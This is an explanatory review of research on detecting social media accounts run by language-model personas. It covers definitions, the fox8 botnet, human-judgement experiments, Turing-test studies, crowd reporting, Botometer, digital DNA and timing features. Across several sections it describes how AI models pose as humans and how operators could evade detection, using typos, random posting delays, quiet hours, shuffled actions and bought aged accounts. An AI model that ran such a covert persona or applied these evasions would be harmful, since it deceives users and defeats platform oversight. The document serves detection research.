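# Can academic social bot detectors catch accounts run by language models?

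## What social bots and LLM-driven personas are, and how detectors are scored

A social bot is a social media account that software controls wholly or partly. Bots multiplied on Twitter (now X) after its launch in 2006 because the company let outside programs post through its public interface and encouraged developers to experiment. Some served journalists and activists, while others spread spam and malware links or flooded political hashtags to drown out the people using them.

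Academic researchers have been building detectors for social bots since about 2010. A detector is usually a classifier, a program that learns from accounts already labelled bot or human and then scores new accounts. Nearly all of this work concerned Twitter. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) attributes this focus to Facebook's public interface, which did not let outsiders study bots there. The bots studied typically posted fixed messages or copied other users in predictable ways, and they could not hold a conversation.

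A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can hold a conversation. An operator, meaning the person or group that runs one or more bots, can now give an account an invented life and leave the writing to a model. People are poor at spotting these accounts. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) found that participants who knew bots were present correctly identified whether other users were bots or humans only 42 percent of the time. In principle, software has more information to work with than a human reader does.

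### Kinds of account

The word "bot" covers many things, including search engine crawlers, customer-service chatbots and home computers controlled by malware. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that the often-repeated claim that bots generate more than half of all web traffic refers to crawlers and similar programs, which don't converse with people.

Definitions of a social bot differ on how much of an account software must control. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, count any account "controlled in part by software". Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, requires control to be "predominantly or completely" by software. A newspaper account that posts every headline automatically, but has an editor who occasionally answers readers, is a bot under the first definition and may or may not be one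 under the second.

A fake account that a person runs by hand is a sockpuppet, and a bot detector that labels it human is correct. Gorwa and Guilbeault proposed keeping "sockpuppet" for manual accounts and "social bot" for automated ones, because the press had been using the two terms interchangeably. For instance, the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg reportedly employed hundreds of people to post under invented profiles, and journalists called these accounts "Russian bots".

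Whether an account is fake and whether it is automated are separate questions, and the answers can change over time. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) gives the example of a user who creates a sockpuppet to win an argument, gradually starts using it as their main account, and abandons the original. A hacker then adds the original to a bot army, so the account under the user's real name is automated while a person runs the one under a false name.

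A cyborg is an account that a person and a program share. Nobody has fixed how much automation makes a human account a cyborg, or how much human involvement makes a bot one. On a strict reading, scheduling a few posts in advance would be enough to make a person's account a cyborg.

Some owners openly label their bots. On Mastodon, a microblogging network with no central owner, they can tick a box that adds a bot icon to the account's profile. The software treats this label as "a visual indication only", according to Mastodon's documentation. The network consists of independently run servers, called instances, which have their own rules and exchange posts with one another ("federate") much as email providers exchange mail. FediDB's directory *Fediverse Software* listed 8,699 Mastodon instances in October 2026, with about 672,000 accounts active each month.

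The label therefore depends on the owner's honesty. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* presents ticking the box as good manners, and gives sports results and weather alerts as examples of what welcome bots post. Individual instances can require more. For example, Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* requires owners to verify their bots with the instance, but doesn't treat an account as a bot just because it schedules posts.

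The accounts at issue here hide that they are automated. In an LLM-driven persona account, a language model writes the posts and replies in the voice of an invented person. The nearest older category in *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, is the "sybil bot", an automated account with a forged identity.

### How a language model runs a persona

According to Yang and Menczer, older bots generally lacked a realistic persona, convincing posts and the ability to converse naturally without a human at the keyboard. A language model can produce fluent text on any subject, and its replies fit what the other person just wrote because it takes the preceding conversation as input. It does not by itself carry information over from one conversation to the next, so to maintain a persona the operator has to store a description of the character and a record of past activity.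 *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) puts persistent identity and memory first in its definition of a malicious "swarm" of AI-controlled accounts.

This disrupts an older division of labour between bots and sockpuppets. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* describes bots as good for flooding a platform and sockpuppets as good for persuasion, because a sockpuppet can build trust with the people it talks to. Building that trust used to require a person for every few accounts.

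The software generally runs in a loop. A program fetches recent posts from the platform, including replies to the account. A rule or a model then selects the next action, which may be to post, reply, repost, follow someone or do nothing. If the action involves writing, the program sends the language model the character description, part of the stored record and the current conversation. The model returns text, and the program publishes it, adds it to the record and waits for the next round.

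The step that selects an account's actions can be quite crude. Yang and Menczer studied "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. The accounts were identifiable because they posted ChatGPT's refusals, so presumably nobody checked the output before it was posted. Yang and Menczer suspect that one probabilistic rule set the type and frequency of every account's actions, and that ChatGPT only wrote the text. In more autonomous designs, the model also selects the actions.

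The difference matters for detection because using a language model to write an account's posts changes their text but not the account's age, posting schedule or list of followed accounts. The operator can change the schedule and the list separately.

It is less clear how much of this work happens without people. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of automation. At the lowest, people use a model to draft and translate. At the second, people direct sets of synthetic personas. At the third, agents adjust their messages and targets according to the response. The highest level, which is speculative, consists of systems that revise their own intermediate goals. They found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and models to come first.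 Mixed teams are difficult for detectors to handle. Gorwa and Guilbeault reported in 2018 that any human involvement was enough to cause errors in classifiers based on account features.

### What a detector can look at

The most accessible signals are in an account's profile and history. Katyal (2026) analysed 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts in *Account-history features for social bot detection*. The bot accounts were about four years old on average, and the human accounts were between six and seven. Operators cannot backdate an account, but they can buy an old one. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old.

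A second kind of signal is the order and timing of actions. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector designed for LLM-driven bots, turns an account's activity into a sequence and measures how well the sequence compresses. If an account alternates between posting and replying all day, its sequence compresses to almost nothing because a very short rule describes it. Human activity is usually less repetitive, so it compresses less. An account and behaviour detector is a classifier that uses an account's profile, its history, and the order and timing of its actions.

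Bot detectors can look for signs of automation in an account's text using simple counts, such as the number of links and hashtags in a post. They can also use a machine-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Social media posts are short, so these classifiers have little text to analyze. Yang and Menczer found that OpenAI's detector gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60 out of 100, higher than the average for the fox8 accounts.

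The fox8 accounts had an average of about 14 followers each from inside the network, with little variation, whereas follower counts among ordinary users are very uneven. Graph-based detectors use this kind of information to classify an account based partly on the accounts it is connected to.

The last signal is an account's similarity to other accounts, which can be seen only by comparing them. The 1,140 fox8 accounts all linked to one or more of the same three obscure, dubious websites. That overlap is hard to explain as coincidence, although a single account linking to an obscure site would be unremarkable.

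Most classifiers assess one account at a time. Coordination detection instead looks for groups of accounts whose actions are too similar to be independent, typically by measuring the similarity of each pair of accounts and then clustering them. It needs no labelled examples. Yang and Menczer thought that even human experts could not easily determine the nature of a single fox8 account by inspecting it, yet the network as a whole stood out.

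The two approaches make different errors. A coordination method may flag human volunteers who post from a shared script, since they are coordinated but not automated. It will miss a lone persona account because there are no similar accounts to compare it with. Yang and Menczer add that researchers define similarity differently from case to case, so a method can be very precise on one network and work poorly on another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect personas with varied language and posting rhythms to weaken the similarity signal further.

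### How to score a detector

For example, one classifier in Katyal's study used only profile and history features. Its reported averages imply roughly the following counts.

| | Flagged as bot | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 931 | 114 | 1,045 |
| Humans | 70 | 1,317 | 1,387 |
| Total | 1,001 | 1,431 | 2,432 |

Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags, 931 of 1,045, or 89 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of humans it flags, 70 of 1,387, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, 931 of 1,001, or 93 percent. The base rate is the share of bots among the accounts examined, which is 43 percent in this dataset.

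Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so adding more humans of the same kind to the sample doesn't change either. Precision is calculated from a column that includes both bots and humans, so with the same detector it would drop to about 15 percent if only one account in a hundred were a bot.

Benchmark papers commonly report two summary figures, accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right (92 percent here). It overstates a detector's performance when bots are rare, since a program that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate if 1 percent of accounts were bots. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.91 here). Because precision depends on the share of bots in the test set, F1 does too.

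All of these numbers depend on a cut-off, which someone has to choose: the detector gives each account a score, and accounts above the cut-off count as bots. A lower cut-off catches more bots but also wrongly flags more humans, so the choice depends on which error is worse. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two errors as having unequal consequences, with missed bots letting the harm grow and false accusations eroding users' trust.

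The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without depending on a particular cut-off. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Katyal's profile-and-history classifier reached 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used only text. A high AUC does not show how many humans the detector would mistake for bots at the cut-off a moderator uses.

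These figures are not a reliable forecast of how well the detector would do on persona accounts. The data come from an older Twitter corpus, and the accounts were labeled by manual review of their profiles, so some labels may be wrong. Of the human accounts, 46 percent carried Twitter's verified badge at a time when few ordinary users had one, so the detector may have succeeded partly by telling well-known people from obscure accounts.

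Whether detectors can catch accounts run by language models depends on at least three questions. Does a detector trained on older bots flag the new ones, whose text and behaviour may look nothing like its training examples? Does a detector retrained on LLM-driven accounts catch them, including those from operators and models absent from its training data? Would either detector be usable on a real platform, where nearly every account it examines belongs to a person?

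## Experiments on whether people can spot LLM-driven accounts

When a platform has no working detector, it depends on people. Users report suspicious accounts, moderators rule on the reports, and researchers often train detectors on accounts that people have labelled by eye. The 42 percent figure given earlier, which is easy to misread, is one measure of how well people spot accounts run by language models. It comes from a small experiment at the University of Notre Dame.

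### The Notre Dame experiment

Radivojevic and colleagues set up a private Mastodon server for 30 bots and a changing group of students. They wrote ten personas and ran each on three models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2. They modeled several personas on fake accounts that had already fooled people. One was based on "Jenna Abrams", a freelance journalist invented by Russian intelligence, whose fake stories reached CNN and the New York Times. Another was based on a group of accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' hosting of a UN climate summit.

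The experiment had three rounds of four days each. Twice a day the researchers posted an item about world politics from a news outlet's X account, and everyone had two hours to reply. After that, 25 percent of the bots kept replying in the first round, 10 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third. Bots had to keep their replies under 280 characters and had no memory of earlier conversations.

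Accounts on the server had names like User1 and User2, with no photograph or biography. The students also had to play personas, such as a baseball fan from Pennsylvania, using the same written descriptions that the bots received. Both conditions probably made the humans harder to recognise than on a real platform. On the other hand, the participants knew that bots were present, and 22 of the 36 survey forms came from students of computer science or engineering.

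After each round, participants received a form listing half of the accounts of each kind and ticked the ones they believed were bots. They could reread the discussions as they did. The 36 forms came from 26 people, because some took part in two rounds. Overall, 42 percent of their judgements were right.

Among these three models, the choice of model made little difference to how well people spotted the bots, and the choice of persona mattered more. F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, ranged from 31 percent for Claude 2 to 36 percent for Llama 2 Chat. Across personas it ranged from 13 to 59 percent. A humorous, optimistic character modelled on the fictitious spokesmen Donald Trump once used was the easiest to catch. The journalist and a young woman who wrote about environmental politics were the hardest. Each persona's score rests on only about 54 judgements of bots, so the exact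 ranking is uncertain, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is wide.

### What the 42 percent measures

The University of Notre Dame's press release *AI Among Us* (2024) reported that participants "got it wrong" 58 percent of the time, and quoted the senior researcher, Paul Brenner, as saying "we can't detect them". That figure might suggest that participants did slightly worse than chance.

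A coin flip is the wrong baseline for participants' accuracy because of how the survey worked. Participants ticked the accounts they suspected of being bots, and every account they left unticked counted as a verdict of "human". Each list held 15 bots and about six humans, so without reading any posts, a participant could have scored about 29 percent by ticking no accounts or about 71 percent by ticking all of them.

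What matters is how often participants ticked bots and how often they ticked humans. The paper's published percentages are enough to reconstruct both. Take GPT-4, for which Radivojevic and colleagues give a recall of 22.77 percent, a precision of 67.76 percent and an accuracy of 60.27 percent. The 36 forms each covered five GPT-4 bots, which makes 180 judgements, so the recall figure means that about 41 of them were ticks. If those 41 ticks were 67.76 percent of all the ticks counted, another 19 or 20 fell on humans. The accuracy figure then fixes the number of judgements about humans, H:

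(41 + H − 19.5) / (180 + H) = 0.6027, which gives H ≈ 219.

The figures for Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2 both imply 219 judgements of humans, of which 19 or 20 were false accusations. That total is close to the 216 expected from the design, which had 36 forms with six humans each. The figures for all three models combined give roughly these counts.

| | Ticked as bot | Left unticked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
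| Bots | 122 | 418 | 540 |
| Humans | 20 | 199 | 219 |
| Total | 142 | 617 | 759 |

People were right in 42 percent of the 759 judgements, ticking 122 bots and leaving 199 humans unticked. The table also shows where the paper's "false negative rate of 55%" comes from, which is the 418 missed bots as a share of all 759 judgements. The term normally means the share of bots that people missed, but that would put recall at 45 percent, and the paper reports 21 to 25 percent for the three models.

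Participants flagged about 23 percent of the bots and 9 percent of the humans. They had some ability to tell the two apart, since a bot was about two and a half times as likely as a human to be flagged. Someone who flagged four accounts at random, about the average number, would have scored 37 percent rather than 42. On a list with equal numbers of bots and humans, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 57 percent.

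The score of 42 percent is low mostly because participants were reluctant to call accounts bots. They ticked 19 percent of the accounts, when 71 percent were bots. Nobody had told them the proportion, and they may have assumed that bots would be a minority. If so, the score partly reflects a wrong guess about that proportion. The same participants and bots would have produced a higher score if the lists had included more humans.

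These counts were reconstructed from rounded percentages and could be off by a few. The judgements are also not independent, because 26 people judged overlapping sets of accounts. Still, "weak discrimination and a strong tendency to say human" describes the result better than "near chance".

### Judging posts without knowing the account

In a follow-up study, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed posts from the same experiment to 1,095 people recruited online. Each person saw the opening post and first five replies from each of two discussions, and ticked the replies they thought bots had written. They could not interact with anyone or look up an account's other posts. The median participant finished the survey in about six minutes.

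Accuracy in the follow-up was again 42 percent, which the researchers called "surprisingly close agreement", although they noted that the errors were distributed differently. The paper gives a "false negative rate" of 49 percent. This must again be a share of all judgements, which leaves about 9 percent for human posts mistaken for bot posts. If it were the share of bot posts missed, 42 percent accuracy would mean that participants had flagged more than half of all posts, but the paper reports that both men and women leaned towards answering "human".

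On those numbers, people flagged bot posts no more often than human posts, whatever the mix of the two in the survey. If 70 percent of the replies came from bots, participants flagged 30 percent of each kind. If 80 percent did, they flagged 39 percent of the bots' replies and 45 percent of the humans'. Rounding could hide an advantage of two or three points, but not much more. So the same 42 percent reflects weak skill in the first experiment and almost none in the second. The obvious difference between the experiments is that the students saw four days of posts from each account, while the survey participants saw one post at a time.

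In the follow-up, only 54 of the 1,095 participants labelled all five replies correctly in at least one discussion, and two of them did so in both. If everyone had guessed by flipping a coin, about 67 would have got at least one discussion entirely right.

The comparisons between groups need the same caution. Men scored 44.4 percent and women 41.1 percent, and people aged 25 to 34 did better than those over 55, but men and younger people also ticked more posts. Bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 replies in the original experiment, so a more suspicious person would tend to score higher even if they were no better at spotting bots.

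### Choosing between a human and a machine

Later experiments avoid this problem by showing people one human and one machine and asking which is which. A general tendency to say "human" can't affect the score, and guessing gives 50 percent. The score can also be read as an AUC, with the participants as the detector.

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, applied this design to Reddit, a site of themed discussion forums. They took real discussions from December 2023 and had a model rewrite every comment, keeping the usernames, the order of replies and the approximate length of each comment. Across 1,205 comparisons, 203 participants picked the human discussion 61 percent of the time. The rate was 66 percent when the alternative was written by GPT-4o and 56 percent when it was written by Llama 3 70B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

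Participants were most accurate when shown eight comments and less accurate with 16, perhaps because they stopped reading carefully. Those who did well mostly mentioned style, saying that the machine-written comments were too formal or polite and had too few typos and too little slang.

The models had no personas in this test, but a detailed prompt told them to include typos, use emojis rarely, leave off full stops and avoid agreeing with other users. *A Collective Turing Test of LLMs* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2026 journal version) also compared participants by their familiarity with Reddit. Participants who at least sometimes used Reddit picked the human discussion 68 percent of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 59 percent for the others. Against Llama 3 the figures were 58 and 48 percent, so knowing how people normally talk on a platform seems to help a little.

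Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the Turing test in which a judge chats live with a person and a model at the same time, then decides which is the person. They gave the models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses its slang (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The first two studies, with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, allowed five minutes for each pair of conversations. A third, with 205 new participants, allowed fifteen minutes and included GPT-5.

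The table puts the results of both projects on the same footing, as the share of comparisons in which people correctly picked the human.

| Setting | Model and instructions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Reddit discussions | GPT-4o, told to write like a Reddit user | 66% |
| Reading Reddit discussions | Llama 3 70B, same instructions | 56% |
| Five-minute chat | GPT-4o, no persona | 79% |
| Five-minute chat | GPT-4.5, no persona | 64% |
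| Five-minute chat | GPT-4.5, persona | 27% |
| Five-minute chat | Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 62% |
| Five-minute chat | Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 44% |
| Fifteen-minute chat | GPT-5, persona | 41% |
| Fifteen-minute chat | Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 44% |

Most judges caught GPT-4.5 when it had no persona, but when it had one, they picked it as the human more often than the real person. This fits the Notre Dame result that the persona mattered more than the model, although that experiment compared personas only with each other and didn't test a bot without one. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do it. This limitation does little to help detection, because an operator has to write the persona only once.

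Tripling the length of the chat did not help the judges spot Llama 3.1 or let them catch GPT-5, the newest model in any of these experiments.

Judges scored 27 percent with GPT-4.5, far below the roughly 50 percent expected if the model had been indistinguishable from a person. This suggests that they were responding to a real difference between the model and the humans but took it as a sign of humanity. Dolan reports that judges tended to trust partners who made small typing errors, didn't know things or answered informally, all of which a prompt can ask for. Software trained on labelled examples might be able to use the same difference to identify the model correctly.

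In these chats with strangers, the judges could ask anything they liked and knew that exactly one partner was a machine. This made their task easier than spotting a machine-run account on social media, where people scrolling through replies rarely question anybody. But the judges couldn't look at months of earlier posts, which made the task harder.

### Readers who know how models write

People who often use language models for writing are far better at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked freelancers to judge 300 English nonfiction articles, half of them written by models. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57 percent of the machine-written articles and about 52 percent of the human ones, which is near chance. Five readers who used them often for writing flagged 93 percent of the machine-written articles and 3 percent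 of the human ones.

A majority vote of the five experts misclassified one of the 300 articles. The vote remained accurate when the researchers had a model paraphrase the articles, and when they prompted o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write in a more human way. Individual experts were less reliable. One caught 17 percent of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the humanised ones because that expert relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

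Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and there is good reason to doubt that the experts' skill transfers directly to them. The experts read articles of up to 1,000 words and looked for words that models overuse, formulaic sentence and document structures, and vaguely optimistic conclusions. A 280-character post holds perhaps 50 words and has almost no document structure. One overused word in a post is weak evidence that a model wrote it, since people use those words too.

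An experienced reader who went through an account's whole history might notice repeated habits that aren't apparent in a single post. The Notre Dame bots averaged about 28 replies each per round, which could add up to as much text as one of the articles. The Notre Dame students mentioned similar patterns when they explained their choices, such as replies with the same rigid structure, perfect grammar and too many hashtags.

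None of the social media experiments described here tested whether people who often use language models are better at spotting LLM-driven accounts. Radivojevic and colleagues did not report how much their participants used language models. Bouleimen and colleagues asked about familiarity with AI assistants but left the answers out of their paper. Expert readers would also be expensive, even if they could spot these accounts. Russell and colleagues paid each reader two dollars per article, so a verdict from five readers cost ten dollars. That might be reasonable for checking a disputed account, but not for screening every new one.

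### Combining many people's reports

Platforms can rely on many amateurs instead of a few experts to spot bots. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed five days of activity on an experimental network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. Software trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) decided when the bots would post, like and follow. It earned rewards for influence and penalties when an automatic detector caught the bots. The researchers do not describe the bots as LLM-driven personas, so the results are more relevant to how people report bots than to how well models write.

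Only 86 of the participants were active. Their combined reports carried real information:

| Reports received | Accounts | Share that were bots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 17% |
| One | 30 | 47% |
| Two | 19 | 63% |
| Four | 7 | 86% |

Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots, so no method of combining participants' reports could have identified them. Participants also showed no sign of improving over the five days. They received no feedback on their reports, just as ordinary users usually never learn whether their suspicions were right.

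La Gatta and colleagues compared the crowd with several automatic detectors, some trained on older Twitter datasets and others that were prompted language models. When they gave more weight to reliable reporters, the crowd's accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 39 to 56 percent for the detectors. They based the weights on each reporter's score on these same bots, which a platform would not have at the start of a campaign. Without weighting, the crowd's accuracy was 58 percent, slightly higher than the best detector's. The crowd's classifications largely differed from the detectors', and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

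### Suspicion on real platforms

In the Notre Dame experiment, where most accounts were bots, people labeled too few accounts as bots. Outside the laboratory, they are likely to label too many, because bots are rarer than people think. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked participants what share of social media accounts were bots. The average answer was 32 percent, and it rose to 38 percent after participants tried to sort twenty profiles into bots and humans. Twitter put false or spam accounts at 5 percent in 2021, and an academic estimate from 2017 put automated accounts at 9 to 15 percent. These sources define bots differently and the true figure is disputed, but the participants' average guesses were well above both estimates.

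People who rated themselves before the task as good at recognising bots did very slightly better than others, but these self-ratings accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in accuracy. Self-ratings given after the task showed no connection with accuracy.

At the rates in the Notre Dame experiment, users would flag 23 percent of bots and 9 percent of humans. If one account in a hundred were a bot, only about one in 40 flagged accounts would be a bot. If one in ten were a bot, the share would be a little over one in five. Real users may accuse fewer humans than the students did, since the people they meet aren't acting out a bot's script. But the false-positive rate would have to fall a long way before one person's suspicion was good evidence.

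Doubtful claims about bots can also spread widely. In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Texty, in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), discussed an unconfirmed story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta said the story appealed to people partly because it is comforting to think one's political opponents aren't real.

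People seldom leave a record of which accounts they suspect of being bots. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, found such a record in the logs of Botometer, a public website from Indiana University that scores Twitter accounts for signs of automation. After removing bulk queries by researchers and programs, Elmas had 1.18 million checks of about 835,000 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. The logs show which accounts people wanted scored, but not why.

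People mostly checked established accounts rather than the stereotypical new profile with a string of digits in its name. The accounts' median age was 1,418 days, about twice that of accounts in a general sample of Twitter activity, and they had almost four times as many followers. Only 4.4 percent were a month old or younger, compared with 9.2 percent in the general sample. Names with long strings of digits were hardly more common than usual. People tended to check accounts when those accounts were posting more than normal, which suggests that people were reacting to the accounts' behaviour.

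As in the reinforcement-learning experiment, agreement between people was informative. Accounts that many users suspected had higher Botometer scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. But 85 percent of the checked accounts were checked only once. Most of the logs also predate cheap language models, so they can't show how people react to LLM-driven personas. If the same habits persist, users will mostly question accounts that are already visible and busy, and a new persona that posts at an ordinary pace may attract no reports.

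## Benchmark tests of account and behaviour detectors

Software can score every account on a network, including quiet ones that no user would report. Most detectors that academics have built for this are account and behaviour detectors, which they tested on Twitter accounts, mostly from before 2021. The bots in those tests predate cheap language models, so the test results measure how well the detectors caught older bots.

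### Botometer

The best-known detector is Botometer, the Indiana University service whose logs Elmas studied. It opened in May 2014 as BotOrNot and had served over a million requests by the time Davis, Varol and colleagues described it in *BotOrNot* (2016). By 2020 it was receiving more than half a million requests a day.

Botometer scored an account by downloading its profile and recent posts and turning them into about 1,200 numbers, called features. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), a study of partisan bots, sorts the features into six categories: profile, friends (the accounts a user follows), social network, timing, language and sentiment. The features include the ratio of accounts followed to followers and how much the gaps between posts vary.

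The features then go to 100 decision trees. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account follows ten times as many accounts as follow it, and every path through the questions ends in a verdict of bot or human. Training selects the questions that best separate labelled bots from labelled humans. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the data, so their verdicts often differ. The account's score is the share of trees that vote "bot", so 73 votes give a score of 0.73.

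The scale of a detector's bot scores depends on the training data and on later adjustments, so a score of 0.73 doesn't mean the account has a 73 percent chance of being a bot. When version 3 of Botometer recalibrated its scores, *Red Bots Do It Better* lowered its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 to keep the same sensitivity.

A classifier built from a single set of decision trees can often miss unfamiliar bots. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Human accounts usually got low bot scores whichever dataset they came from, but unfamiliar bots tended to get low scores too, so the classifiers misclassified many of them as human.

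This seems to be because different kinds of bot stand out on different features. Fake followers, which operators sell to people who want to look popular, stood out by the ratio of accounts they followed to followers they had. Older spambots that advertised products stood out by their use of adjectives. A decision tree that relies on one of these features won't necessarily flag bots that stand out on the other.

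Version 4, released in 2020, therefore added a separate set of trees for each of six kinds of bot: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, political "astroturf" bots, financial bots and a catch-all group. It kept the general classifier, whose job became to recognise humans. If the general classifier gives a bot score of *s*₀ and the specialised ones give *s*₁ to *s*₆, the software compares

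1 − *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₆

and the classifier with the largest value decides the score. Suppose the general classifier gives 0.2, which counts as 0.8 in favour of "human". If the fake-follower classifier gives 0.9, it wins and the account scores 0.9. If no specialised classifier goes above 0.6, the general one wins and the account scores 0.2. A persona account that resembles none of the six kinds would probably end up in the second position.

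The new design did about as well as the old one on familiar kinds of bot, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.97, and the released version reached 0.99. The new design did better on unfamiliar data. Across six datasets, which included stock-promotion bots and accounts labelled in studies of German politics, average recall rose from 42 to 84 percent and average precision from 52 to 64 percent, though two of the six datasets overlapped with the training data.

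Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also pooled the datasets into one test of 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans, where version 4 had a recall of 86 percent and a precision of 70 percent. Those figures imply that it flagged about 3,500 of the humans, a false-positive rate of roughly 39 percent. The labels may explain some of these errors, because nearly three-quarters of the pooled accounts came from a stock-market dataset whose makers labelled bots by signs of coordination, which a classifier judging one account at a time can't check. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) also questions many of the labels in Botometer's training data.

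The modular design does make retraining easier. Version 3 already had more than 67,000 training examples, so a few hundred examples of a new kind of bot hardly affected its choice of questions. Version 4 trains a separate classifier on the new examples, which learned a held-out dataset faster. With enough labelled examples, someone could in principle add a classifier for LLM-driven personas in the same way. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide for researchers, recommends labelling accounts in the setting being studied and training a new classifier on them, but says this is often not feasible.

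Botometer can no longer fetch an account from X and score it. It depended on access to the platform's data, and in February 2023 WIRED's *Twitter’s API crackdown will hit more than just bots* reported that the company was about to end free access and charge at least $100 a month. Indiana's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) released a replacement, Botometer X, in June 2024. According to OSoMe's *botometer*, the notes to its software package, Botometer X looks up scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, so it has no scores for accounts created since then.

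Users can still get a new score by submitting account data they have obtained themselves, according to *Botometer Pro Api*, an Indiana University catalogue entry. The archived scores come from BotometerLite, a simpler model that needs only one tweet. A single tweet comes with the account's profile details but can't show the order or timing of the account's activity.

### Digital DNA

Botometer reduces an account's behaviour to averages and spreads, which lose most of the information about the order of its actions. In *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) kept the order by writing each account's history as a string of letters, with A for an original tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. They called this string "digital DNA". It could have up to 3,200 letters, because Twitter provided at most 3,200 tweets per account.

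In a hypothetical example with two bots and one person, both bots run the same program, which alternates between tweets and retweets. The second bot's record happens to start one step later.

| Account | Last 12 actions | Longest stretch shared with bot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot 1 | ATATATATATAT | – |
| Bot 2 | TATATATATATA | 11 letters |
| Human | ACCTAACATTCA | 2 letters |

The stretch must match exactly and without gaps. Bots 1 and 2 share TATATATATAT, while the human shares only AT or TA with either.

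With thousands of accounts, the software finds the longest stretch that at least two accounts share, then at least three, and so on up to the whole group. Among humans, the shared stretch shrinks quickly as the number of accounts rises, but among bots that run the same program it stays long until the number approaches the size of the botnet, then shortens sharply. The method uses the steepest drop as its cutoff and labels the accounts that share the long stretch as bots. It needs no labelled examples, but the sample must contain several similar bots.

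A detector can judge a single account by how well its string compresses. *TRACE-Bot*, the detector for LLM-driven bots, uses a similar string built from three letters and compresses it with zlib, a standard program that replaces repeated stretches with short references to an earlier appearance. Bot 1's string reduces to something like "AT, six times". In the human string, no stretch of three letters occurs twice, so zlib has nothing worth replacing.

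The detector then divides the compressed size by the original size. This gives repetitive accounts a low ratio, although the paper describes their ratio as higher. Irregular strings shrink less, but they still shrink because a file normally uses eight bits per letter and three possible letters need fewer. The ratio is least informative for accounts with few posts because every compressed file has a fixed overhead.

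Bots could try an obvious way to evade digital DNA: doing the same things in a random order. Cresci and colleagues simulated this by shuffling each bot's string 1,000 times. The shared stretches got shorter but remained much longer than those of humans, because the bots mostly repeated one kind of action while humans divided their activity fairly evenly among the three kinds. Even in random order, a string that is nine-tenths T contains long runs of T. They acknowledged that future bots with more varied actions might escape, and suggested a looser measure that allows gaps in the match.

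*Social Fingerprinting* tested digital DNA on known botnets, and *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018) applied it to live data on 25,957 suspicious accounts that tweeted about stocks. Twitter later suspended 9,490 of these accounts, and digital DNA had labelled 94 percent of the suspended ones as bots. The suspensions give the method some outside support, although Twitter may have suspended accounts for reasons other than automation.

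### Posting times

A digital DNA string doesn't record the timing of an account's actions, so an account that retweets ten posts in ten seconds has the same string as one that retweets them over a month.

The simplest timing measure uses the gaps between one account's posts. A program that posts every 30 minutes has gaps that don't vary, whereas a person might post three times in five minutes and then not again until the next day. In tests by Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, the spread of these gaps was the second most informative feature for identifying fake followers. A random delay before each post removes the regularity, but the account will still post all night unless the operator also schedules hours without posts.

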